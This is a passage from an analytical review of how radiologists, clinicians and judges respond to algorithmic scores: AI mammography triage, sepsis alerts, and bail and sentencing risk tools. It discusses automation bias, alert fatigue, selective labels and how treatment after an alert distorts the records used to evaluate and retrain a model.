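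Lång and colleagues concluded from the unchanged false alarm rate that the AI had caused no harmful automation bias. The unchanged rate is evidence against radiologists following wrong flags, but it provides little evidence about whether low scores wrongly reassured them, which would lead to missed cancers among those exams. Jeremy Wolfe, a Harvard specialist in visual search quoted in Diagnostic Imaging (2025), notes that people miss more targets as targets become rarer. Radiologists reading exams with scores of 1 to 7 found six cancers among 30,464 women. It is unclear whether they would have found more without knowing the score, and extra cancers found among the high scores could hide such a loss in the overall figures.

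Nobody ran the AI on the control group's exams during the trial. In January 2026, Lång told Allegretto, in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*, that her team was now doing so. Researchers will then be able to compare low-scored exams that radiologists read with the score against those read without it, and do the same for high-scored exams. This would separate a change in how radiologists read from the effect of sorting much better than any result so far.

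### Higher recall in Spain

The trial in Córdoba went further than MASAI. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that the same exams from 31,301 women went through two processes. In one, two radiologists read every exam without AI. In the other, the software cleared the 19,917 exams it scored 1 to 7, and two radiologists read the remaining 11,384, about 36%, with AI support.

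The AI process found 228 cancers, compared with 198 for ordinary reading. It also raised recalls from 4.8% to 5.5% of women, a relative increase of 14.8%. The trial's standard allowed a relative increase of at most 5%, so OncoDaily must be right that recall failed to meet it, although Allegretto wrote in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that it had.

Because both processes covered the same women, a different mix of patients can't explain the extra recalls. These all came from the third of exams that radiologists still read, so recall there rose by more than 15%. The exact increase depends on how many women with low scores the ordinary readers recalled, since the AI process recalled none of them. In the German control group, 15% of recalls came from exams tagged normal. If the Spanish share was similar, the ordinary readers recalled about 1,275 women from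 the exams with scores of 8 to 10 and found 187 cancers, a yield of 15%. The readers with AI recalled about 450 more women from the same exams and found 41 more cancers, a yield of 9% for the additional recalls.

A lower threshold produces falling returns of this kind. On the same assumption, c fell by about 0.5 on the exams that radiologists read, while d′ rose by perhaps 0.7, so both the threshold and the available information seem to have changed. The estimated rise in d′ is probably too high, because the calculation leaves out cancers that both processes missed. These estimates also don't show why radiologists recalled more. They may have known that the remaining exams were riskier than average (about 2% showed cancer, against 0.8% of all exams) and rightly required less evidence. Or the AI's marks may have made them suspect spots that they would otherwise have passed.

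The results by exam type somewhat favour the marks as the explanation for the rise in recall. Recall rose by 1.3 points on ordinary mammograms and stayed about the same on tomosynthesis, although the software removed nearly two-thirds of the exams of each type. If radiologists had lowered their thresholds simply because the easy exams were gone, recall should have risen for both.

The AI process missed 24 cancers that ordinary reading found. The software had cleared 11 of those women without a radiologist reading their exams, and radiologists with AI support had cleared the other 13.

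### Simulated recall and live recall

The Spanish increase in recalls is hard to reconcile with results from historical replay. In the review by Sossavi and colleagues, all five simulations of AI triage produced fewer recalls than the original radiologists had made, while the one live triage trial, MASAI, had slightly more. This is partly because a simulation that clears low-risk exams removes the recalls made on them and leaves every other recorded decision unchanged, so the total cannot rise unless the software itself orders recalls.

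Eisemann and colleagues calculated from the German data that, if nobody had read the exams tagged normal, recalls would have been 15% lower than in the control group and the gain in cancers detected would have been 16.7% instead of 17.6%. When radiologists in Córdoba worked under such a policy, with different software and with marks on the images, recalls rose by 15%.

Recalls don't rise in every live programme, however. They fell by 20.5% in Denmark after AI entered routine screening, according to results cited by De Vries and colleagues, and hardly changed in PRAIM. So a simulation can predict too many recalls or too few, and a programme can't correct a simulated recall rate just by adding 15%. De Vries and colleagues also simulated triage for Aberdeen, and forecast up to 31% less reading with little change in recalls. They note that the forecast assumes changes in workload don't affect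 readers' performance.

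## Doctors and nurses responding to sepsis alerts

Sepsis alerts reach doctors and nurses while they are busy with other patients, whereas radiologists open each mammogram when they are ready. Most sepsis alerts are also false. For both reasons, staff may respond less over the months. When they do respond, their treatment changes the records that hospitals use to evaluate and retrain the model.

In sepsis, the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. The CDC's *Sepsis Program Activities in Acute Care Hospitals* reports at least 1.7 million adult hospital stays and 350,000 deaths from sepsis a year in the United States. Early antibiotics improve the odds of survival, but the first signs, such as fever and a fast pulse, are common in patients who don't have sepsis.

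### From score to alert

Epic Systems builds the Epic Sepsis Model, one of the most widely used warning systems, into its electronic health records. Every 15 minutes the model turns the latest data in a patient's record into a score from 0 to 100. The hospital picks a threshold, and a score above it sends an alert to a nurse or doctor, who decides whether to examine the patient, order blood tests or start antibiotics. The alerts steer attention towards some patients and away from others, but this is not a deferral policy because the software never settles a case itself.

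Most sepsis alerts are false because sepsis is rare. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model's second version on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. In each system, they set the alert threshold so that the model flagged 60% of sepsis cases. At the University of Michigan, 4.1% of patients had sepsis, and the model gave no alert for 83% of the others. At those rates, 410 of every 10,000 patients have sepsis, and the model flags 246 of them. It also flags about 1,630 of the 9,590 patients without sepsis, so only 13% of its roughly 1,876 alerts are correct.

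An alert of this kind still raises the probability that a patient has sepsis from 4.1% to 13%, and the absence of an alert lowers it to 2%. On a ward where a fifth of the patients had sepsis, 47% of alerts from the same model at the same threshold would be correct.

The 13% counts each patient once, but a patient whose score stays high can set off repeated alerts. When Wong and colleagues counted every score above the threshold, they found that staff would get 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours substantially reduced the number of alerts, but most of those that remained were still false.

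### The main deployments

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7% of them with sepsis. The area under the ROC curve was 0.63, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model flagged 18% of stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Other outside tests of this version found areas from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

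The second version clearly outperformed the first on the same patients in the 2026 test by Wong and colleagues. Its area under the curve was 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84, and 13% to 26% of its alerts were correct, against 7% to 14%. Performance varied a lot between hospitals, and so did the threshold needed to catch 60% of cases, which was a score of 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory in Atlanta. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore get far too many alerts or far too few.

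Johns Hopkins ran a different system, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), in five hospitals between April 2018 and March 2020. It owns part of the company that licenses the software. TREWS shows an icon beside the patient's name instead of a pop-up. A doctor who opens it can see the reasons for the alert and record whether the patient has sepsis. TREWS flagged 6.7% of 469,419 hospital visits, including 82% of the visits in which the patient had sepsis.

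Doctors and other prescribers recorded a judgment on 89% of the TREWS alerts, 53% within an hour and 73% within three hours. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they judged. When researchers later classed the patient as having sepsis, the clinicians had confirmed 71% of the alerts and dismissed the rest. The published counts imply that they also confirmed about 25% of the false alerts. Those two rates give a d′ of about 1.2 and a c close to 0, so the clinicians distinguished correct alerts from false ones moderately well and had little bias toward confirming or dismissing them.

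Clinicians in emergency departments were 22% more likely than others to judge an alert on a septic patient within three hours. Clinicians were also more likely to do so if they had recently dealt with another TREWS alert, and less likely if their unit had received many alerts in the previous 24 hours. They more often dismissed correct alerts in the evening and at night, and for patients who were younger, lacked typical symptoms or were severely ill in other ways.

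It is less clear whether sepsis alerts save lives. When a clinician confirmed a TREWS alert within three hours, the patient got antibiotics a median of 1.85 hours sooner than patients whose alerts were not confirmed in that time, after adjustment. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, reports that the death rate was also 18.7% lower in relative terms for patients with promptly confirmed alerts. But it rates this comparison at serious risk of bias, because clinicians may respond faster when patients are more obviously infected or shifts are better staffed. A doctor who has just confirmed sepsis will also treat it sooner than one who has just ruled it out, whatever the alert contributed. A second study in the review, also not randomised, found that mortality was 17% lower after a hospital introduced a different model than before.

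Randomised trials differ on whether sepsis alerts speed up treatment. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a Thai trial in which 68% of patients in the alert group got antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% under usual care. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, another 2026 review, covers a trial by Scott and colleagues in which sites switched on a septic-shock alert at different times, in random order. About 39% of patients got early treatment with or without the alert, and it had no material effect on shock or the time to antibiotics. An alert can speed up treatment only if staff believe it and it gives them new information.

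### Does response fall with exposure?

A low response rate may only mean that most alerts deserve to be dismissed, although hospitals often blame it on "alert fatigue". Fatigue implies a lasting decline in appropriate responses from baseline, so detecting it requires following the same people over time.

Embi and Leonard (2012), in *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts*, tracked how 178 physicians responded over 36 weeks to alerts asking them to consider a patient for a clinical trial. Health Data Management's *Study* reports that the response rate began at about 50%, fell by 2.7% in each two-week period and then levelled off, with 35% still responding in week 36. The fall was clearly more than chance. But ignoring a trial alert harms no patient directly, so doctors may tire of these alerts sooner than they would of sepsis warnings.

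Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, found no such general decline. They analysed three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians around New York, who each typically received more than 4,000 care reminders a year and accepted about a fifth of them. Only six reminders were both new and common enough to follow over time. Acceptance of five of them did not peak early and then decline. Acceptance of the sixth, for flu vaccination, did fall, probably because patients seen late in the season had already had the vaccine elsewhere.

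The number of alerts mattered more than their age. Clinicians' acceptance rates were 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference. These figures compare different clinicians rather than the same clinician over time, so other differences between their practices could explain part of the pattern.

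There is less evidence on how responses to predictive alerts change over time. The TREWS results pool up to two years of use, which could hide a decline, although clinicians with recent experience of the system responded more. At Yale, staff acknowledged 13% of more than 140,000 alerts from the Epic model in the first ten months of 2023, according to AgileMD's *Sepsis Alliance Webinar Recap*. AgileMD sells a rival product and had a reason to choose an unflattering figure, and a single average can't show whether the rate was ever higher. A nurse may also respond at the bedside without acknowledging the alert.

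### Distrust, overload and old news

Staff may ignore an alert because they have learned that it is usually wrong, because they get too many alerts to deal with, or because they already know the information it contains. Each explanation has some support and calls for a different remedy.

How much clinicians learn to distrust an alert should depend on how often it is right. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* describes an emergency department where a rule-based sepsis tool had produced so many false positives that clinicians disengaged. The team then built a statistical model and, to limit false alarms, chose a threshold with a detection rate of 76% instead of the 80% it had aimed for. In interviews for *Desired Characteristics of a Clinical Decision Support System for Early Sepsis Recognition*, clinicians said they were particularly frustrated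 by alerts that block the screen until someone answers them.

TREWS also fits this explanation, since about a quarter of the patients it flagged had sepsis and staff responded to nearly all of its alerts. But TREWS also differed from the Epic model in its display, its training sessions and the attention its developers gave it. A better test would be to measure responses before and after a hospital replaced a poor model with a good one. The four health systems in the 2026 test made such a change without altering the rest of the workflow, but Wong and colleagues studied the model's accuracy, not how staff responded to it.

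Overload should rise and fall with the number of alerts, even when the alerts are accurate. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* describes how the University of Michigan switched off its Epic alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained of too many. COVID-19 patients have fevers and fast breathing, so the model flagged many of them as septic. EHRIntelligence reports that across the 24 hospitals, the share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% to 21% while the number of patients fell by 35%. The number of patients setting off alerts each day therefore rose by roughly half, at a time when staff were already stretched. The slower response on TREWS units with many recent alerts also points to overload.

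An alert that gives staff no new information should get a weak response from the first day, and ignoring it does no harm. Clinicians in a children's intensive care unit had often identified severe sepsis before the alert fired, according to *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening*.

In the 2021 Michigan test, the first Epic model flagged 6,971 hospital stays. Of these, 843 involved patients with sepsis, and only 183 of those patients had not received antibiotics in time. About one in 38 flagged stays therefore involved a septic patient whose treatment was late, which gives a rough estimate of how rarely the model provided new information. The alerts cannot have caused the prompt treatment of the other septic patients, because the researchers excluded stays in which staff could have received an alert.

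Repeated alerts make it hard to separate the explanations for why clinicians reject them. In a study by Ancker and colleagues, clinicians who had rejected a reminder once rejected 88% of its repeats for the same patient. The study counts this as evidence of overload, but a doctor who has considered a question and answered it has no reason to answer differently a month later unless the patient has changed. Cutting repeats would help either way. Improving the model would help with distrust, but it would do little about alerts that tell clinicians what they already know unless it also alerted them earlier.

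### When the model reads the doctors' suspicion

A model can alert late because it learned from the doctors' own actions. The first Epic version used antibiotic orders as an input, so a patient's score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues measured how much this mattered in 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024). In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, staff had ordered a lactate test, blood cultures, antibiotics or fluids before the patient met the formal definition of sepsis.

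| Scores that count | Area under the curve | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any of these orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the Epic model does no better than chance, and Kamran and colleagues conclude that it could not find sepsis before clinicians did. But the model's reliance on clinicians' actions doesn't explain all of the final drop. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no information about orders, and its area under the curve fell from 0.60 to 0.51 over the same two steps. The Epic model's fell by 0.15, so perhaps 0.09 of that drop reflects how hard sepsis is to predict early in a hospital stay.

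Using each patient's highest score during the stay may also have lowered the area under the curve. Patients without sepsis were in hospital for a median of 86 hours, whereas those with sepsis met the definition after a median of five. A longer stay gives more chances for a high score, so this method would lower the area for any model.

The second Epic version performed much better on a similar test. Wong and colleagues counted only the model's scores from before the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order, and its performance was still 0.80 to 0.90. Correct alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before those orders, depending on the hospital.

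*Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports on a survey in which 153 clinicians read vignettes of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics seven hours before the patient met the formal definition of sepsis used to train many models. A model could therefore predict that moment perfectly, several hours ahead, and still alert a good doctor only after they would have started treatment.

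### Treatment that changes the record

If staff treat a patient in time after an alert, they may prevent the organ damage. The record then shows an alert without sepsis, which looks the same as a false alarm. If early treatment prevented sepsis in a third (82) of the 246 correctly flagged patients in the Michigan example, the recorded detection rate would drop from 60% to 50% and the share of alerts that were right from 13% to 9%, even though the model had not changed.

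The record can also err in the opposite direction, because the usual research definition of sepsis requires orders for cultures and antibiotics as well as signs of organ damage. If an alert prompts a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics for a patient whose kidneys are failing for another reason, that patient counts as a sepsis case the model predicted. If this happened to 82 of the 1,630 falsely flagged patients, the model would look better than it is.

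| What happens after the alerts | Recorded sepsis cases | Recorded detection rate | Alerts recorded as right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing changes | 410 | 60% | 13% |
| Treatment prevents 82 cases | 328 | 50% | 9% |
| Extra orders create 82 cases | 492 | 67% | 17% |
| Both | 410 | 60% | 13% |

These figures are invented, and the coincidence in the last row is deliberate, but they show why a stable sepsis rate is only weak evidence that the alerts had little effect. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that alerts may have inflated the model's measured accuracy by changing when doctors ordered antibiotics and cultures. They argue that the effect was probably small, since sepsis rates did not change after the second version replaced the first. But the two effects could cancel out, and the first version was already sending alerts during the comparison period.

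Some direct evidence suggests that responding to a score can reverse the pattern the model learned. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation* describes a study by Gallo and colleagues in which nurses and doctors were called to a joint review when a patient's score for general deterioration, not sepsis, passed a threshold. Patients just above and just below the threshold were almost equally ill. At the threshold, the review reduced the share of patients who needed their care escalated by 10.4 percentage points. In that hospital's data, patients just above the threshold therefore did better than those just below it, and a model retrained on the data could learn that the warning signs were harmless.

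Lenert and colleagues argued in 2019 that successful models would undermine themselves in this way. This is one case of the general problem of retraining on data that a model has altered. In 2023, Vaid and colleagues simulated the problem with intensive-care records and found that models lost accuracy after retraining. Because the simulation assumed the effects of treatment, it doesn't measure how much real sepsis models have deteriorated. The sepsis example above is also a calculation rather than an observation. By contrast, Kamran's finding that the first Epic model lagged behind the doctors comes from real hospital records, as does the change at Gallo's threshold.

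Patients whose care teams receive no alerts would provide a record free of both distortions. Syfrah, a site that tracks clinical trials, lists a completed trial that randomly assigned hospital inpatients to no alert, an alert to the nurse, an alert to the prescribing clinician, or alerts to both, with a target of 12,284 participants. It also lists a second trial of the same design in emergency departments, with a target of 25,668. Both used simple rule-based alerts, but the design would work equally well for a predictive model. A hospital could judge the model on the group without alerts and compare that group with the others to measure the staff's response.

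## Judges given risk scores

Judges never find out what a defendant they kept in jail would have done if released, whereas doctors who dismiss a sepsis alert usually find out whether the patient got worse. These missing outcomes make it hard to measure how accurate judges are, with or without a risk score, and how a score changes their decisions.

A risk score in court estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a hearing or commit another crime. Most scores are checklists that add up points for factors such as age, past convictions and missed hearings. Before trial, judges consider the score when setting bail, the condition (often a sum of money) on which an arrested person may go home. After a conviction, they consider it when choosing a sentence. Judges nearly always make the final decision, so the score is advice and not a deferral policy.

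| Court | What the judge gets | What the judge may do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kentucky, bail, from 2011 | A risk level by phone, with advice against money bail if the level is low or moderate | Overrule the advice by giving a brief reason |
| Virginia, sentences for drug, theft and fraud offences, from 2002 | A ticked box recommending an alternative to jail or prison, if the score is low | Follow it or not; both count as keeping to the guidelines |
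| Virginia, sentences for sex offences, from 2001 | A ticked box that raises the top of the recommended range, if the score is high | Use the extra range or not |
| Dane County, Wisconsin, bail, 2017–2019 | Three scores and a recommendation | Accept, change or ignore it |

### Kentucky's advice to be lenient

In Kentucky, a court officer phones the judge within 24 hours of a defendant's arrival in jail, describes the case and gets a bail decision within minutes. The officer calculates a risk score from 0 to 24 but tells the judge only whether the level is low (0–5), moderate (6–13) or high (14–24). In June 2011, a new law made it compulsory to discuss the level and advised judges not to require money from low- and moderate-risk defendants. Because the law did not change the score, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) could separate the effect of a recommendation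 from the effect of a prediction.

Albright assumes that judges weigh two costs. Requiring money may keep the defendant in jail. Releasing the defendant without it may end in a missed hearing or a new arrest, for which people will blame the judge. A judge therefore requires money when

P(misconduct) × cost of a visible mistake > P(jail) × cost of jailing someone

P(misconduct) is the chance that the defendant misbehaves if released without money bail, and P(jail) is the chance that a defendant who has to pay stays in jail. Suppose that P(jail) is 50% and that a judge minds a visible mistake five times as much as a jailing. This judge requires money when P(misconduct) is above 0.5 ÷ 5 = 10%. If a recommendation shifts some of the blame away from the judge, so that the judge minds a mistake only four times as much as a jailing, the threshold rises to 12.5%. The threshold changes even though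 the judge has learned nothing new about the defendant.

Albright analysed about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. Before the law, judges required no money bail in 31% of low- and moderate-risk cases. Afterwards, that share rose by 15 percentage points relative to high-risk cases, for which the law gave no recommendation. Most judges already used the risk levels before the law, so the rise suggests that the recommendations did more than pass on predictions.

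Some of this rise could come from judges who began using the risk levels only because of the law. To allow for that, Albright compared defendants just below and just above the line between moderate and high risk. Those just below it got lenient bail more often, by 6.5 percentage points before the law and 12.7 after, so the law added 6.2 points. At the line between low and moderate risk, where defendants on both sides get the same advice, the gap was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after. This suggests that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases. Correcting for the other 20% leaves an effect of 4.6 to 6.2 points. Because 16% of defendants just above the high-risk line got lenient bail, this is an increase of 30% to 40%.

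Leniency also rose from 66% to about 81% for people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Any judge could see without a score that these defendants were low-risk.

The advice clearly affected judges' decisions beyond the effect of the prediction itself, but it is less clear that it did so by reducing blame. Judges who overruled the advice had to give a reason, even one as brief as "flight risk", and some may have followed it only because it came from the legislature. There is separate evidence that personal consequences affect experts' judgments, for instance from tennis umpires whose calls a machine can publicly overrule, but Albright's data can't separate the effects of blame, inconvenience and obedience.

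Legal scholar Megan Stevenson's study of the same law, *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), found a marked early change in bail decisions but only a small increase in releases, and both faded as judges returned to their old habits. Albright's data end two years after the law, so the 30% to 40% figure covers only the early period. If the advice had changed decisions only by shielding judges from blame, its effect should have lasted as long as the advice did. The decline suggests that the advice worked partly because it was new, or that judges came to doubt it would protect them.

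Kentucky also had a programme that released low-level arrestees automatically, so judges could not return to old habits. Strictly speaking, this is a deferral policy, though a crude one. In *No Money Bail, No Problems?* (2025), Albright estimates that the programme cut total hours in detention by 43% and raised missed court dates by 3.3 percentage points. Rearrests rose by 0.7 points, which could be due to chance.

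### Virginia's sentencing scores

Virginia set out to divert a quarter of its nonviolent offenders from jail and prison, and its sentencing commission built a score to identify those least likely to commit another felony. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared defendants just on either side of the score's cut-off, who differed little except in whether they were recommended for diversion. Those who just qualified went to jail or prison 6 percentage points less often, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Judges followed the recommendation in only 44% of the cases where they received it. These figures also reflect prosecutors' decisions, because most convictions come from guilty pleas that prosecutors help negotiate.

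The share of nonviolent defendants whom judges locked up did not change. Sentences grew by about 10% for the fifth of defendants with the highest predicted risk and shrank by about 7% for the lowest fifth. The commission meant the score only to reduce punishment, but judges seem to have treated an empty box as a warning. This resembles the contingent criterion model, with judges setting a higher threshold for prison when the box is ticked and a lower one when it is empty. Judges came to rely more on the score, but their average threshold stayed the same.

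New felony convictions within three years did not fall, although locking up riskier people should have reduced crime. The main estimate is a rise of about one percentage point. One likely reason is that the score was a weak predictor. Stevenson and Doleac's *Online Appendix* (2023) gives it an area under the ROC curve of 0.58, which corresponds to a d′ of only about 0.3. A more flexible model with more data reached only 0.59, so the weakness came more from how poorly a criminal record predicts future crime than from the checklist.

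Judges were also systematically lenient towards the youngest defendants, even though youth was one of the most important factors in the risk score. Being under 30 added 13 points, while five or more previous incarcerations added nine. The table converts estimates from the appendix into percentages. It compares defendants with the same risk score and recommended sentence, and adjusts for differences between judges.

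| Defendant | Sentence compared with similar defendants |
| --- | --- |
| Under 23 | 23% shorter |
| Female | 12% shorter |
| Married | 8% shorter |
| Unemployed | 7% shorter |
| Black | 13% longer |

The leniency towards young people looks deliberate, since courts have long treated youth as a reason for lighter punishment. After judges began using the score, the incarceration rate of under-23s rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. It would have risen by 15 points if judges had followed the score completely. In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that strictly following the score would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened young people's sentences. The longer sentences for Black defendants have no comparable justification.

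The score's influence faded here too. The jump in sentence length at the cut-off was largest in the first two years and had shrunk by the next overlapping two-year period. In most later periods, it was too small to distinguish from zero. Judges diverted 45% to 50% of low-risk defendants in the early years and 35% to 40% later. The commission raised the cut-off in 2004, which added slightly riskier people to the low-risk group, but this affected too few defendants to explain much of the decline.

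Stevenson and Doleac suggest that judges noticed the tool most when it was new and their training was recent, or that they tried it and found it unhelpful. In a survey of Virginia judges, 38% said they relied mainly on their own experience. One judge said of the score, "I also don't go to psychics." Judges may also worry about their own standing. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) argues that a score that misrepresents risk can undermine the legitimacy of the official who uses it.

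The sex-offence score had the opposite effect from the one intended. It could only lengthen the recommended range, but after its introduction the share of people convicted of rape whom judges locked up fell by 5 percentage points, and sentences fell by about 24%. The score gave no probability of reoffending, so it is very unlikely to have taught judges that these defendants were less dangerous. Stevenson and Doleac think, and several judges told them, that judges could cite a low score in their defence if a defendant they had treated leniently committed another crime. Albright's model has the same mechanism, and here it changed the threshold judges applied to the whole group.

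Court records don't show how long a judge thought about a case, so nobody knows whether effort changed in either state.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Judging whether any of these shifts improved decisions requires knowing which decisions were right. For bail, the usual test is whether the defendant would have missed court or committed a crime if released. Researchers can observe this only for defendants who were released, a limitation they call the selective labels problem.

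Suppose a judge with no risk score decides 1,000 cases, releasing 700 people and jailing 300. Of those released, 105 misbehave, so the judge was right to release the other 595. Anywhere from none to all of the 300 people in jail would have misbehaved if released, so the judge's accuracy could be as low as 59.5% or as high as 89.5%. The records can't narrow this range because they don't show what the jailed people would have done.

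The gap also distorts the AI's column. Suppose 100 defendants have files that look identical. The judge releases 60 after noticing something the files leave out, such as an employer who came to court to vouch for a defendant, and 6 of the 60 misbehave. Of the 40 the judge jails, 12 would have misbehaved if released. The true rate for all 100 is 18%, but a model trained on the released defendants learns 10%. A designer who relied on these records would think the AI could safely release all 100, and would overlook the judge's ability to tell them apart. If the judge had jailed people at random, the released defendants would be a fair sample of the 100, but the records don't show whether the judge did so.

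Jail also changes the outcomes that are recorded, as treatment after an alert does in hospitals. Virginia defendants just above the cut-off were 8 percentage points less likely to face new felony charges within three years than those just below it, because judges locked more of them up for longer.

When cases are assigned to judges at random, researchers can estimate how often some jailed defendants would have misbehaved if released. Suppose strict judges release 60 of every 100 defendants, of whom 7 misbehave, and lenient judges release 90, of whom 18 misbehave. Random assignment makes the two groups of defendants alike. If lenient judges release everyone whom strict judges would, the 30 extra releases account for 11 extra cases of misconduct. The estimated misconduct rate is therefore 37% for defendants whom strict judges would jail and lenient judges would release. Researchers still have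 to extrapolate to the 10 in every 100 whom even lenient judges jail.

Another problem is deciding which decisions count as correct. Virginia's judges knew that young defendants were more likely to reoffend and were lenient anyway. If decisions are scored only on reoffending, this leniency looks like a prediction error, and a deferral policy trained on those scores would take young defendants' cases away from judges for the wrong reason.

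### The Dane County trial

A randomised trial avoids much of this difficulty. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), Imai and colleagues describe one in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which the case number determined whether the judge received the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). The review *Man and machine* (2026) calls it the first field trial to randomise risk assessments for judges. The PSA uses nine facts about a defendant's age and criminal history to produce a score for the risk of missing court, a score for the risk of a new crime and a yes-or-no flag for violence. A separate set of rules turns these into a recommendation.

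The PSA had little overall effect on the judges' decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. There were hints that it made decisions milder for women and stricter for men with high scores. The small overall effect is not surprising, since the PSA mostly summarises a criminal record that the judge can already read and so, like many sepsis alerts, may have added no new information.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), a later analysis of the trial by Ben-Michael and colleagues, examines whether the PSA made the judge's decisions more accurate. A decision counted as correct if the judge released a defendant on a signature who would then behave well, or set cash bail for one who would have misbehaved after such a release. Nobody can observe how defendants given cash bail would have behaved if released on a signature, but randomisation makes it possible to compare accuracy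 with and without the PSA. Suppose that each group has 1,000 defendants and that the judge releases 700 in each on a signature. Without the PSA, 140 of the 700 misbehave, and with it, 120 do. Apart from chance, both groups contain the same number of people who would misbehave, so with the PSA the judge must have set cash bail for 20 more of them and released 20 more people who would behave well. That makes 40 more correct decisions, although the accuracy in each group remains unknown.

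In the real data, the recommendations did not improve the judge's accuracy, and following the PSA automatically would have done worse than the judge. The second comparison is less exact. When the algorithm would have released someone who got cash bail, we don't know what that person would have done without it, and this missing outcome doesn't cancel out.

A weakness of the trial is that it randomised by case, so a judge could see a PSA in one hearing and none in the next. A judge who learned something from the scores, for example that missed hearings matter more than old convictions, might apply it to every case. The trial would then understate how much the scores change judges' decisions, because they would also have influenced decisions in the group without scores. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) used the Dane County data to simulate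 how biases in judges' responses change the estimated effect.

*Triage Score* (2026) uses another randomised trial of the PSA to estimate the value of decisions by the judge alone, the judge with the PSA, and the PSA alone. Its method lets a court weight some mistakes more heavily than others. The method relies on researchers seeing everything the judge saw, so the team used generative AI to account for the written police statements in each file.

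### Which judges gain from overriding

Averages may hide a few judges who improve considerably on the algorithm. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail decisions in an American city where judges could override an algorithm's recommendation. They found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these overrides were no better than random choices. The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm, and seemed to make more use of relevant information that it lacked and to react less to dramatic events. Albright notes that the same research also found that judges become harsher after a local arrest for a violent crime unrelated to the defendant, a shift in their threshold that no evidence justifies.

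This result and the one from Dane County, where the judge did better than the algorithm, may both be right. The two studies cover different courts and tools, and a recommendation depends on a threshold that somebody chose as well as on a prediction. Kentucky's legislature advised leniency for 90% of defendants when judges had been granting it to 32%, and it could have set the threshold almost anywhere using the same scores. An algorithm that ranks defendants well will still do worse than a competent judge if its threshold is badly set.

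For a deferral policy, the 10% are the judges worth sending cases to. Angelova and colleagues measured their performance when they could see the recommendation, which is the right measurement for a system that shows it. It does not establish how well the same judges would do without a recommendation.

Judges' reliance on the algorithm also varies over time. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova and colleagues found that just before the vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates barely changed. If a court measured its judges' reliance during an election season, the figure would be out of date within months.

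## Child-protection screeners given risk scores

Child-protection workers, like judges, get scores that forecast what may happen to people, and they seldom learn how their decisions turned out. Researchers can check these workers' decisions better than judges' decisions, because a badly hurt child usually goes to hospital whether or not anyone has investigated the family. One randomised trial used hospital records and found that children fared better when workers saw the scores, although the workers investigated high-scoring families no more often than before.

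### The decision and the score

A referral begins when someone, often a teacher, doctor or police officer, calls a hotline to report possible child abuse or neglect. A screener or a small team then decides whether to send an investigator to the home. They use the caller's account and the family's records, and often have only a few minutes to decide. American agencies investigate about half of all referrals. A child left in danger can die, and a needless investigation burdens a family and often stigmatises it.

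In several counties, software now gives screeners a risk score from 1 to 20. The software uses government records about the people named in the referral, such as earlier referrals, to estimate the chance that the child will go into foster care within two years. In one Colorado county, a score of 1 means a chance below 0.5%, a score of 15 means 14% and a score of 20 means 48%. The score leaves out what the caller has just reported, so a family with a long history can score high over a trivial complaint, and a first report of sexual abuse can score low.

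Workers make the final decision with all of these tools, so none is a deferral policy, though some come with a default that takes effort to override. Rhema Vaithianathan directed much of the research behind the scores. She and her colleagues built the tools in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, and in Colorado, and she is an author of two of the studies below.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

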